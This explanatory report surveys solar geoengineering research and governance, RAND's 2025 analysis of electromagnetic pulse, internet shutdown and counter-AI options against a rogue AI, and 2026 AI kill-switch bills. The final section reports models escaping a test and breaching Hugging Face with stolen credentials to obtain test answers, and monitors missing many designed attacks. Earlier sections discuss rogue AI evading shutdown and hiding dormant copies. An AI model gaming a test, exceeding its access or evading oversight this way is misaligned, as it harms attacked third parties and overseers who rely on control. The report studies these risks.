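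Crutzen wrote that people could stop the injections at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its prior state within a few years. That is true in the first year or two, but stopping after several decades would cause termination shock, the rapid return of the warming that the injections had masked. He also suggested using the scheme as an escape route if the world warmed by more than 2°C, or by more than 0.2°C a decade. Warming has already passed the second threshold, and no government has responded to it as an emergency.

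Scholars disagree about how much the essay mattered. Ina Möller, a political scientist at Wageningen University, points out in the SRM360 retrospective that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department had already held workshops on the subject in 2003 and 2004. She thinks these may have done as much as Crutzen to start research. But the number of papers rose sharply after 2006, and his reputation probably made it safer for younger scientists to write them.

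### The official assessments

The Royal Society reported first, in September 2009, after a year's study by twelve academics led by John Shepherd. They divided geoengineering into two kinds, removing carbon dioxide and reflecting sunlight, and preferred the first because it deals with the cause of warming. But reflecting sunlight might be the only way to lower temperatures quickly in a crisis. The press release, *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009), described the techniques as very likely to be technically possible. The academics thought governance might be harder than the science. They recommended a ten-year British research programme at about £10 million a year and a voluntary code of practice.

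US intelligence agencies and science bodies funded the National Research Council committee that reported in 2015. The committee opposed any deployment large enough to alter the climate, and called sustained use "irrational and irresponsible" unless people cut emissions or removed carbon dioxide at the same time. But it supported research, mainly of kinds that would also improve ordinary climate science. It considered the moral hazard that a well-governed research programme would distract from cutting emissions, and judged that the dangers of climate change now outweighed this risk, though it measured neither.

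The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) put the cost of a research programme at $100 million to $200 million over five years, plus about a fifth as much again for governance and public engagement. It recommended outdoor experiments only where nothing else could supply the data, with each releasing less material than everyday sources such as fireworks or airliners. The committee also wanted "exit ramps", points at which the programme could end. In the news release *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (Lowry, 2021), the committee's chair, Chris Field of Stanford, said the research might show that solar geoengineering deserved no further consideration.

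All three committees thought the method could probably cool the planet, opposed using it for now and wanted more research.

### What it would take to deliver

The cost estimates use different targets, which makes them easy to misread.

| Estimate | Target | Sulphur dioxide a year | Delivery | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Replace the cooling lost by cleaning up air pollution | 2 to 4 million tonnes | Balloons and artillery | $25 billion to $50 billion |
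| 2018 | Halve the growth in heating over 15 years | 0.2 million tonnes, rising to 3 million | 8 aircraft, rising to nearly 100 | About $2.25 billion on average |
| 2025 | Cool the world by about 1°C | 8 to 16 million tonnes | About 250 to 500 aircraft (calculated below) | Low tens of billions |

The first row is Crutzen's. The second comes from Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner, who asked aerospace companies about real aircraft and found that no existing model could carry a heavy load to 20 kilometres. Designing one would cost roughly $3.5 billion, including the first engines, but would require no new science. Each aircraft would carry about 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it in flight, producing twice that weight of sulphur dioxide. The fleet would make about 4,000 flights in the first year and 60,000 in the fifteenth.

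The third row comes from the Royal Society's 2025 briefing, as summarised in Particle.news' *Royal Society Says Coordinated Sun‑Dimming Could Cool Earth*. It gives no number of aircraft, but Smith and Wagner's figures supply a rough one:

1. To deliver 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the aircraft must carry 4 to 8 million tonnes of sulphur.
2. At 25 tonnes a flight, that is 160,000 to 320,000 flights a year.
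3. Smith and Wagner's aircraft each make about 630 flights a year, so the fleet would number about 250 to 500.
4. At their price of about $1,400 per tonne of sulphur dioxide, the bill is $11 billion to $22 billion a year.

That agrees with the Royal Society's range. The fleet would be smaller than a large airline's. Every 15 to 30 months, the programme would release as much sulphur as the Pinatubo eruption did.

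Estimates of the sulphur needed have risen since 2006. Crutzen scaled down from Pinatubo and calculated 0.75 watts per square metre of cooling for every million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere. On his figures, and assuming that doubled carbon dioxide warms the world by 3°C, cooling it by 1°C would take about 2 to 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The newer estimate is about four times that, partly because Crutzen expected continuous injection to produce smaller droplets than a volcano does. In later models, fresh sulphur tended to settle on existing droplets, and bigger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner. A fourfold error in the tonnage barely affects the case for injection, because the cost remains tiny next to the alternatives. The National Research Council put it at no more than a tenth of the cost of decarbonising the world economy, but noted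 that such estimates leave out a proper monitoring system and compensation for people harmed.

### Side effects and who decides

Solar geoengineering would be cheap to deliver, but it carries environmental risks and its effects would be hard to measure. The Pinatubo eruption thinned the ozone layer by about 2.5 per cent worldwide, and a permanent programme would delay the layer's recovery. The Royal Society says it cannot rule out that reflecting sunlight would worsen the climate in some places, and it cannot say which. Natural variation is so large that scientists might need decades to detect the effect on temperature confidently, and an effect on a single monsoon would be even harder to detect.

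Blame would be a serious problem, because if a country suffered a drought during the programme, neither it nor the countries flying the aircraft could prove whether the particles had caused it. Weart recalls that in 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of working to stop Iranian clouds from raining. A government would have better grounds for suspicion if other countries were actually spraying sulphur overhead. No agreed body exists to choose the temperature, and the National Research Council warned that one country could act alone.

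No treaty clearly settles whether geoengineering is legal. C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* describes a 2010 decision by 193 governments under the Convention on Biological Diversity as a de facto moratorium on geoengineering. But the decision is not binding and exempts small scientific studies, and the United States never joined the convention.

### Two experiments that never flew

Scientists have tried to move from modelling to outdoor tests. SPICE, a British project that began in 2010, planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. The test was meant to show how a long tether and pipe behave in the wind, as a step towards a much higher balloon, and could not have affected the climate. The funders delayed it in 2011 so that the team could consult the public, and the scientists cancelled it in 2012. Matthew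 Watson, who led the project, cited the lack of rules for such work and a patent application for the delivery system filed by two people involved in the project. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

Harvard's SCoPEx experiment was meant to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up, which would then fly back through the plume to measure it. In 2021 the team planned a first flight from northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The project's advisory committee recommended a pause, and Harvard ended the experiment in 2024.

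Neither test posed a significant physical danger. The objectors had a legitimate worry about where the tests might lead. But such objections have also left some of the uncertainty about droplet growth and plume mixing unresolved, because nobody has made the measurements. The same thing happened with nuclear excavation.

### Schemes that assessors judged impractical

Ocean iron fertilisation had seemed even cheaper. In parts of the ocean, especially around Antarctica, plankton have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron. A tanker load of iron compounds can set off a huge bloom, which absorbs carbon dioxide and carries the carbon down if the plankton sink.

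Field trials confirmed that adding iron to the ocean can cause plankton blooms, but the blooms don't reliably carry carbon to the deep ocean. In a 2004 experiment in the Southern Ocean, at least half of the bloom sank below 1,000 metres. In 2009, an Indian and German team put about six tonnes of iron into 300 square kilometres of the same ocean, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom near the surface, so little carbon sank. How much carbon sinks depends on which species grow and what eats them, and nobody can control either.

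Companies had meanwhile begun planning to fertilise the sea and sell carbon credits. Governments agreed a moratorium on large-scale trials in 2008. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, voted to prohibit fertilisation except for research, but that amendment has not entered into force. The National Research Council noted in 2015 that nearly all previous studies had found that the risks of fertilisation on a useful scale outweighed the benefits. In 2021 a different National Academies committee still called for a substantial research programme, because it wanted better evidence before anyone deployed the technique.

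In a September 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Science*, Martin Siegert, a glaciologist at the University of Exeter, and more than 40 colleagues rejected five proposals for protecting the polar regions: stratospheric particles, giant underwater curtains to keep warm water away from glaciers, thickening or brightening sea ice, pumping water out from under ice sheets, and ocean fertilisation. They judged each on its effectiveness, feasibility, risks, cost and governance, and on whether it could reach the necessary scale in time. Each would cost at least $10 billion to set up and maintain, and an 80-kilometre curtain would cost about $80 billion over a decade, in seas that few ships can reach. An earlier proposal to thicken the ice over a tenth of the Arctic had called for ten million wind-powered pumps.

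Researchers who favour such work replied that the review counted the drawbacks of each idea without weighing them against the damage from melting ice, and that engineers need to test early ideas before anyone can dismiss them. The first objection is partly fair for stratospheric particles, which the reviewers put in the same class as the curtains. They did so because particles do nothing in the polar night and little over ice that is already white, and because of termination shock and the lack of governance. But those problems are quite different from needing ten million pumps. Engineers could probably build the aircraft in ten years, while nobody has a comparable plan for the pumps or the curtains, and more research seems unlikely to overcome the problem of the Arctic's size.

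### Should anyone study it?

The main argument for research is that a desperate leader might one day decide to cool the planet, and scientists who had refused to study the method would be unable to warn of the consequences. The National Research Council added that governments would need to be able to recognise an unauthorised attempt and measure its effects. In 2023, more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, signed an open letter in favour of research.

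In Utrecht University's *Researching a technofix for the climate is dangerous. Or maybe it's essential?*, the political scientist Jeroen Oomen debates the subject with the climate physicist Claudia Wieners. He objects to comparing the research to fire insurance, because insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas he thinks research into climate modification raises the risk of catastrophe. Frank Biermann, also of Utrecht, and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement in January 2022, and several hundred academics have since signed in support. Under the agreement, governments would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. Ordinary climate research would continue. The campaigners' main argument is that the world should not develop solar geoengineering because no existing institution could govern it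 fairly.

The campaign is probably right about today's institutions. But the governments most likely to sign the agreement are not the ones most likely to act alone. If a government outside it did start flights, neighbouring countries would know less about the likely effects than they could have. The campaign's strongest argument is that research could build momentum towards deployment. The National Academies partly agreed, conceding that a research programme could create a community with an interest in deployment or give politicians an excuse to weaken their targets.

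That last worry is moral hazard, and unlike most of the people who invoke it, climate researchers have tried to measure it.

- Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of a group of more than 650 Germans about stratospheric particles, then let everyone spend real money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about the particles bought more offsets.
- Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) found in an experiment with about 3,000 Americans and Britons that reading about geoengineering made opinion on climate science less polarised.
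- Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2014) surveyed Britons and found that the people likeliest to say geoengineering would weaken their own efforts were those already sceptical about climate change.
- Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran a game in which one player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering while the others, the citizens, paid to prevent a simulated disaster. Citizens kept paying when the policymaker used it. Policymakers expected them to slack off, so they avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

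These results are fairly consistent, and they suggest that hearing about the option does not make ordinary people complacent. One explanation is that it frightens them, since a problem that calls for dimming the sun must be bad. But the main worry was about governments and fuel companies, which set emissions, and the evidence about them is poor because nobody can run an experiment on them. Weart records that in the years after Crutzen's essay, opponents of regulating greenhouse gases took up geoengineering as the answer. They had opposed regulation before, so it is hard to tell whether the idea changed any policy or only gave them another argument.

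### The position in 2026

The Royal Society believes that Britain now has the largest national commitment to climate-cooling research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, is spending £57 million on its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, and the Natural Environment Research Council is spending £10 million on modelling. Together these come to only two-thirds of the £100 million over ten years that the Society asked for in 2009. ARIA is also funding small outdoor experiments, the stage at which SPICE and SCoPEx failed. The agency says that each experiment must first pass an environmental assessment and involve local people, and that it does not fund deployment.

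The Royal Society's 2025 briefing concluded that reflecting sunlight could reduce many of the harms of warming if countries coordinated it, but could worsen some regional changes if they did not. The briefing made no concrete policy recommendations (Harvey, 2025, *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering*). In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers had already called for a moratorium on deployment across the European Union. By May 2026, the European Parliament's researchers were setting out ways to govern the research itself (Erbach, 2026, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*).

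The United States has not set up the programme that the National Academies recommended, and Tennessee and Florida have banned solar geoengineering. Private investors have moved faster. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025, more than ARIA is likely to spend in any one year. The company is not required to publish its findings.

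## Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and counter-AI: the RAND study of 2025

A government that chose to cool the planet would need years to design and build the aircraft, but one facing a rogue AI that had spread around the world might have only days. Somebody would therefore have to study its options in advance. Vermeer made a first attempt in a November 2025 paper with sixteen pages of analysis. No government commissioned it, and RAND paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts. The same group had recently published *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on mock crisis meetings about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

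### The scenario

Vermeer considers only the worst kind of loss of control. In this scenario, the rogue AI has spread worldwide or soon will, can keep running without human maintainers, and may control physical systems as well as digital ones. The authorities have already concluded that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people in general and to the survival of the US government. The paper therefore does not address how they would detect the AI or agree that it is dangerous.

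Vermeer limited his analysis to options with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. Three qualified: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and counter-AI tools. He briefly considered bombing power stations and computing sites, and using high-powered microwave weapons, but dropped these options because they would be hard to use on a global scale. He also excluded local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to data centres, as well as anything that needed long negotiations with other countries and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He expects the local and non-technical measures to be critical parts of any full strategy, so the paper covers only the options that might remain after they had failed.

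### What a pulse does to electronics

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. In 1962 the United States set off a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Vox, the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away.

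Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. E1 arrives within billionths of a second and induces high voltages in anything that conducts. E2 resembles the effect of nearby lightning. E3 lasts much longer and drives currents through long power lines, as a severe solar storm does. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it is the part that damages electronics.

The standard worst case for E1 is a field of 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, and beyond a certain size a bigger bomb hardly raises it. The voltage in a short conductor is roughly

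V = E × L

where E is the field and L is the length of the conductor. One centimetre of metal therefore picks up 500 volts, which could destroy a small component connected to it.

Walls reduce the field a lot. Shielding of a given number of decibels (dB) cuts it by a factor of 10^(dB/20), so 20 decibels means a tenfold cut. Vermeer gives 20 decibels for a building with metal siding and no windows; masonry and concrete provide less. He takes the figure from the US government's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (CISA, 2019), which recommends at least 30 decibels for more critical sites. The peak field is also in dispute, because Los Alamos calculated 25,000 volts per metre for one notional one-megaton burst. The table applies the formula to both peaks.

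| Shielding | Voltage in 1 cm of metal, 50,000 V/m peak | Voltage in 1 cm of metal, 25,000 V/m peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 250 |
| 20 decibels (metal building, no windows) | 50 | 25 |
| 30 decibels (recommended for more critical sites) | 16 | 8 |

These voltages are for a bare centimetre of metal. Longer wires collect more energy, so a device on a long cable is at much greater risk than an unconnected one. The risk also depends on the device's orientation, whether it is switched on, and how well it is protected against static electricity.

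### Four assumptions about the pulse

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable answer to a rogue AI only if four things were true.

1. It would damage or disrupt the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive counterattack.

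**Damage.** The best public tests of modern equipment come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American power industry, which began a three-year project with 63 utilities in 2016. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) summarises the results. At laboratories in Charlotte and Knoxville, engineers tested digital protective relays, which detect faults on the grid. They exposed some relays directly to a simulated pulse and sent surges down the cables of others. The relays withstood direct exposure better than expected. Surges were a greater threat than expected, because the relays failed at lower voltages and the models showed the cables picking up more voltage. A control house with metal on all six sides adequately protected the relays from the pulse in the air.

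The project did not test AI servers, but its results suggest where they would be weak. The walls of a large data centre might stop most of the field, and its optical fibres would not carry a surge, so the pulse would most likely get in through the power cables. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, that a pulse might fail because some data centres have shielding. He cites *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* (Davis, 2022), a report from the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry. But Davis found that most operators had no protection against a pulse and left it out of their risk assessments. A pulse might well shut down an ordinary commercial data centre, but a few hardened government or military sites would probably keep running. An AI with copies in both would be left with those at the hardened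 sites.

**Weapons.** A single burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres get more than three-quarters of it. The rest is division:

- The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so blanketing it would take about 80 bursts. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.
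- A tenth of the Earth's land is 15 million square kilometres, which means about 150 bursts.
- All of the Earth's land would take about 1,500.

The United States has thousands of warheads, but they may not be suited to this job. The bursts would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere, and nobody knows how long the intervals would need to be.

The number of bursts needed depends heavily on the threshold of three-quarters of the peak field. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, one burst 125 miles up can produce an E1 pulse over about three million square miles, nearly the area of the contiguous United States, though the pulse weakens with distance. If a weak field were enough, one or a few bursts might suffice instead of 80. If servers sit behind metal walls, even 80 might be too few,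 since a tenfold cut in the field matters far more than the difference between 75 and 100 per cent of the peak. The figures of 50 to 100 and 150 therefore show the rough scale of the problem, but a planner couldn't rely on them as a requirement.

Vermeer assumes that there would be enough weapons to hit a nation's data centres, which are a small set of targets. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, though, they could cut the power there with much less harm. The pulse is most attractive when nobody knows where the AI is, but it would then take hundreds of bombs.

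An electromagnetic pulse strikes hospitals, water pumps and telephones as well as servers. Americans have long argued about how much it would harm the power grid, and some experts have warned of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. Power Magazine reported that research by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did not support this. EPRI thought that a pulse could cause a regional voltage collapse, in which the grid fails across several states, but was unlikely to cause widespread damage to large transformers. Utility Dive quotes Randy Horton, who led the research, rejecting the claim that nine out of ten Americans would die.

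EPRI's conclusion depends on several critical assumptions. Its final analysis used an E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre, but CISA advises planners in its guidelines to prepare for 85. EPRI expected a normal recovery only if utilities had first protected their equipment against E1. The analysis also covered only the transmission system, and Horton told EPRI Journal that a real pulse "would hit everything". Engineers from Sandia National Laboratories and a relay manufacturer wrote in *HEMP Testing of Substation Yard Circuit Breaker Control and Protective Relay Circuits* that the effect on the rest of a substation was not well known. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force reviewed EPRI's report and published its objections in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019).

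The dispute about the grid hardly affects Vermeer's question. If the critics are right, the pulse would be a disaster for the people it was meant to save, and if EPRI is right, the power would come back fairly soon for the AI as well as for everybody else. The pulse would help only if the AI's hardware were more fragile than humanity's, and Vermeer worries that it may be less fragile. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people had lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it.

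**Retaliation.** The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Without credible advance warning, Vermeer writes, this would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Bursts in space would set few cities on fire and so produce little soot, but a nuclear reply against cities could bring on a nuclear winter. The bursts would also break the 1963 test ban treaty, which covers outer space as well as the atmosphere. Vermeer does not discuss the treaty, which a president who believed humanity's survival was at stake would probably ignore.

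A warning would help, but other governments might not believe it, and the scenario leaves no time to persuade them. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly if the effect had to be global. Retaliation seems his strongest objection, because better knowledge of electronics wouldn't remove it.

### Shutting down the internet

In some rogue AI scenarios, the system copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. Shutting down the internet is meant to stop both. This would be difficult because engineers built the internet to survive the loss of its parts, and it has few central points that anyone could turn off. Vermeer considers three layers of the internet.

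| Layer | What it does | How much of it there is |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Lets separate networks tell one another which paths lead where | About 200,000 networks |
| Names | Translates names such as vox.com into numerical addresses | 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, with nearly 2,000 copies worldwide |
| Physical links | Carries the traffic | More than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables, active or planned |

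The figures date from 2025, and counts vary by source. The PeeringDB directory listed just over 1,000 exchange points (buildings where networks connect to one another) with more than one network attached.

Routing depends on a small group of very large providers, but most of them are probably outside the United States. The US government would have to take control of nearly all of them simultaneously. Network operators also watch for sudden changes in routing, and many have systems that reverse them automatically.

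The naming system looks easier for the United States to disrupt, since nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters there and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The effect would be slow, because computers all over the world keep temporary copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. It might also do little to an AI, which could use numeric addresses directly instead of the names people rely on. This seems to be the option the United States could most nearly carry out alone, but it also seems to be the least effective against an AI and the most disruptive for ordinary users.

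Disconnecting the physical links would be the most thorough approach, but Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible to achieve in time to be useful. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents, but cutting them all would not disable connections within each country, satellites, or the private networks built by large technology companies. Traffic is concentrated in a minority of sites, so a partial disruption is much more feasible.

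Gruetzemacher (2026), a researcher at Wichita State University and one of the RAND study's two peer reviewers, thinks that a partial disruption may be worth having. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, he argues that responders can disrupt an AI without a complete shutdown, though he concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading.

Barnett puts the size of a leading open model, one that anybody can download, at around one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. By a rough calculation, a surviving link at 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, could carry the whole model in about 22 hours. At one megabit a second it would take three months. A severe disruption could therefore greatly slow the spread of new copies. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a message of a few hundred words is about a billion times smaller than the model.

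Shutting down the internet would do large and immediate harm to society, because industrial control systems, banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces all use it. Vermeer expects massive economic damage, and significant harm to people, unless governments had prepared. He assumes the United States could take control and leaves aside whether the law would allow it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined a much smaller task, forcing the disconnection of a facility inside the United States. Officials would have to reach many private companies to block every path, and the laws they might use are ill-suited to the job, untested, or both.

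### Why disconnection would leave the AI in place

Cutting a network stops copies of an AI from spreading but does not remove the existing ones. A leading model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips to train, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Each isolated copy could therefore keep working on its own machines. Vermeer says that people would have to eradicate the copies by some other means, and organise the effort without the internet.

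Gruetzemacher gives this problem more weight than Vermeer does. He divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. Restoring the networks before the AI is gone "essentially resets the clock", he writes, and the AI might have hidden dormant copies to wait for that moment. The only sure method he can think of is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the infrastructure altogether. He doubts that governments would do either. The pressure to reconnect would be enormous after weeks without any sign of the AI, even though it might only be waiting.

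Shutting down the internet is quite similar to solar geoengineering. Both suppress a problem without removing it, and both are dangerous to stop. But a country would suffer every day it stayed offline, while the geoengineering flights would be cheap.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves across computers and use up the capacity that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and, unlike a shutdown, could in principle remove it completely. Neither tool would require destroying power lines or cables.

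To work, the tools would have to get into the same systems as the rogue AI and adapt as fast as it did. The hunter/killer would also have to stay under human control, which conflicts with these requirements. Tight limits on its independence may make it lose to an unrestricted opponent, but removing them might turn it into a second rogue AI. Even an off switch built into the digital vermin is a risk, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

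The hunter/killer's one real advantage could be computing power. Its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find capacity on other people's machines. If capability depends mostly on computing power, that might make up for the limits. But the advantage shrinks if the rogue AI already controls data centres, which is quite possible in Vermeer's scenario, where the AI has become deeply embedded in important systems.

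Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative and says it is too early even to determine most of the technical requirements for the vermin. He still considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed with the paper when Vox asked him, but was more sceptical about this part. Vox compared the vermin to the cane toads that Australia imported in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads left the beetles alone and killed many other species.

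Vermeer suggests combining the options, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and a pulse as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would reverse the first two. Counter-AI does not quickly cut off the power, networks or computers that a rogue AI depends on, so he thinks it belongs in the clean-up after containment. His order makes sense when time is short, but counter-AI tools that spread over the internet cannot reach isolated machines once it is down. Somebody would have to carry the tools to those machines or reconnect them a few at a time. Vermeer's order lets the tools spread, but the rogue AI can still spread too. Neither of them works out this trade-off. The pulse fits badly with both plans, since it might destroy the computers that the tools run on.

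### How far the conclusions hold

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that countries should coordinate and plan before a crisis. Because the tools are so weak, he considers it essential to prevent such a crisis. He told Vox that "we have only bad options left to us" in this extreme case, though he considers an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction improbable.

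The paper has drawn little published criticism so far, and most responses have come from people who share its concerns. Soares and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. So the conclusions still need testing against the paper's own assumptions.

The conclusion that the tools are weak depends heavily on the extreme scenario. Several of Vermeer's objections assume an AI clever enough to find new routes, do without the domain name system and defeat the digital vermin. If the AI is assumed to be capable enough, every countermeasure fails almost by definition. Other objections do not depend on the AI's abilities. Nuclear powers might retaliate, walls weaken a pulse, and the world has a great many cables. These objections rule out the pulse in nearly any scenario, as well as a complete internet shutdown, but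 they are much weaker against partial disconnection.

A less capable AI would leave better options. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that investigators can identify. In that case, responders could detect the system, revoke its access, and have the developer shut it down before resorting to forced disconnection or cutting the power. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) asks AI developers to prepare quicker, more flexible containment measures of this kind. These measures may also fail, but Vermeer's paper provides no evidence that they would, because he excluded them.

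It is unclear how likely the extreme scenario is. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers were especially alarmed that summer by runaway bots that got onto the internet and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI could escape, but surviving worldwide against a determined effort to remove it is much harder than escaping.

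Vermeer considered only options the United States could carry out alone, found them poor and recommended cooperation, but did not study any cooperative option in detail. Cooperation would clearly help in some ways, since governments that had agreed on a plan in advance would be less likely to mistake it for an attack and could give orders to network companies in their own countries. It would not reduce the protection that a data centre's walls give against an electromagnetic pulse, and Vermeer doubts that even a cooperative effort could disconnect every exchange point. Gruetzemacher also argues that no single country could manage a widely spread AI without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

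The analysis is short, which matters most for the pulse. Vermeer took the area a burst would affect from a figure in a 2010 report and did no modelling of his own. He also says that there is no practical way to resolve the uncertainty about damage and that the effects are probably unknowable without a real pulse, which seems too strong. EPRI learned a good deal about relays from simulated pulses in a laboratory, and engineers could test racks of servers and their power supplies the same way. Such tests could not reproduce the failure of a whole region, but they could show whether the pulse has any chance of doing what its supporters want. Since the danger of retaliation would remain, it is doubtful that the tests would be worth the money for this purpose alone, although data centre owners might want the results.

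The case for prevention holds up best against these objections. One can prefer avoiding the emergency without showing that every countermeasure will fail. Barnett reaches a similar view, but he argues that once developers have trained a dangerous model, nobody can reliably verify that every copy is gone, so governments should preserve their ability to stop the training. Vermeer did not compare methods of prevention, however, so his paper gives no guidance on how to divide money between preventing a crisis and preparing for one.

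A third option is to make society harder to attack. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience and thinks governments could start immediately, without slowing AI development or waiting for researchers to make AI reliably safe. Resilience includes building safeguards that software cannot override, such as physical shutdown controls on power stations, and preparing food supplies, medicines and electricity for the disruption that a response would cause. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum essay replying to another RAND paper, points out that successful hardening would protect people against malicious humans with powerful AI as well as against a rogue system.

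Vermeer estimated the harm from an internet shutdown for a world that has not prepared for one. If hospitals, food distributors and banks could work offline for several weeks, a shutdown would do far less harm, and Gruetzemacher expects that leaders would then be more willing to order one.

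## Cutting the power: the AI kill-switch proposals of 2026

Vermeer's study left out local measures, such as revoking an AI system's access or switching off the building it runs in. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain took these up in 2026, the same year that AI models from a leading company broke into another company's systems. In practice their proposals, usually called kill switches, would require a series of steps by several companies and officials, because a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once and, as Axios puts it, there is "no single plug to pull".

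### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and they broke in to get the answers to the test. FindLaw reports that they used stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. At least one of the models was not yet on the market. The models seem to have been trying to improve their score, not to spread or do damage.

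OpenAI apologised and called the breach a "new kind of security incident". It also changed its procedures so that an AI monitor reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

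That is a company's claim about its own system, made with hindsight. If it is right, OpenAI lacked an alarm in July. It was running the test itself, so its staff could presumably have stopped the models if they had known what was happening. But alarms are unreliable too. Axios reports that Anthropic, a rival AI company, tested its own monitoring ten times against each of 40 specially designed attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

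### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the same week as OpenAI's disclosure of the breach. The printed draft is dated 13 July, so the breach drew attention to the bill but did not shape its contents.

The bill would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it the previous year. It would need to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely. According to DW, the company would do this by disabling or slowing technical processes, not with a physical switch.

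The Homeland Security Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Four kinds of event count:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
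- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The last of these is very broad, and AI systems already do things their makers did not intend. The Secretary would have wide discretion, limited mainly by the requirement that any order be proportionate.

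| Step | Deadline or limit |
|---|---|
| Government issues rules requiring the shutdown capability | 90 days after the bill becomes law, then yearly |
| Government publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
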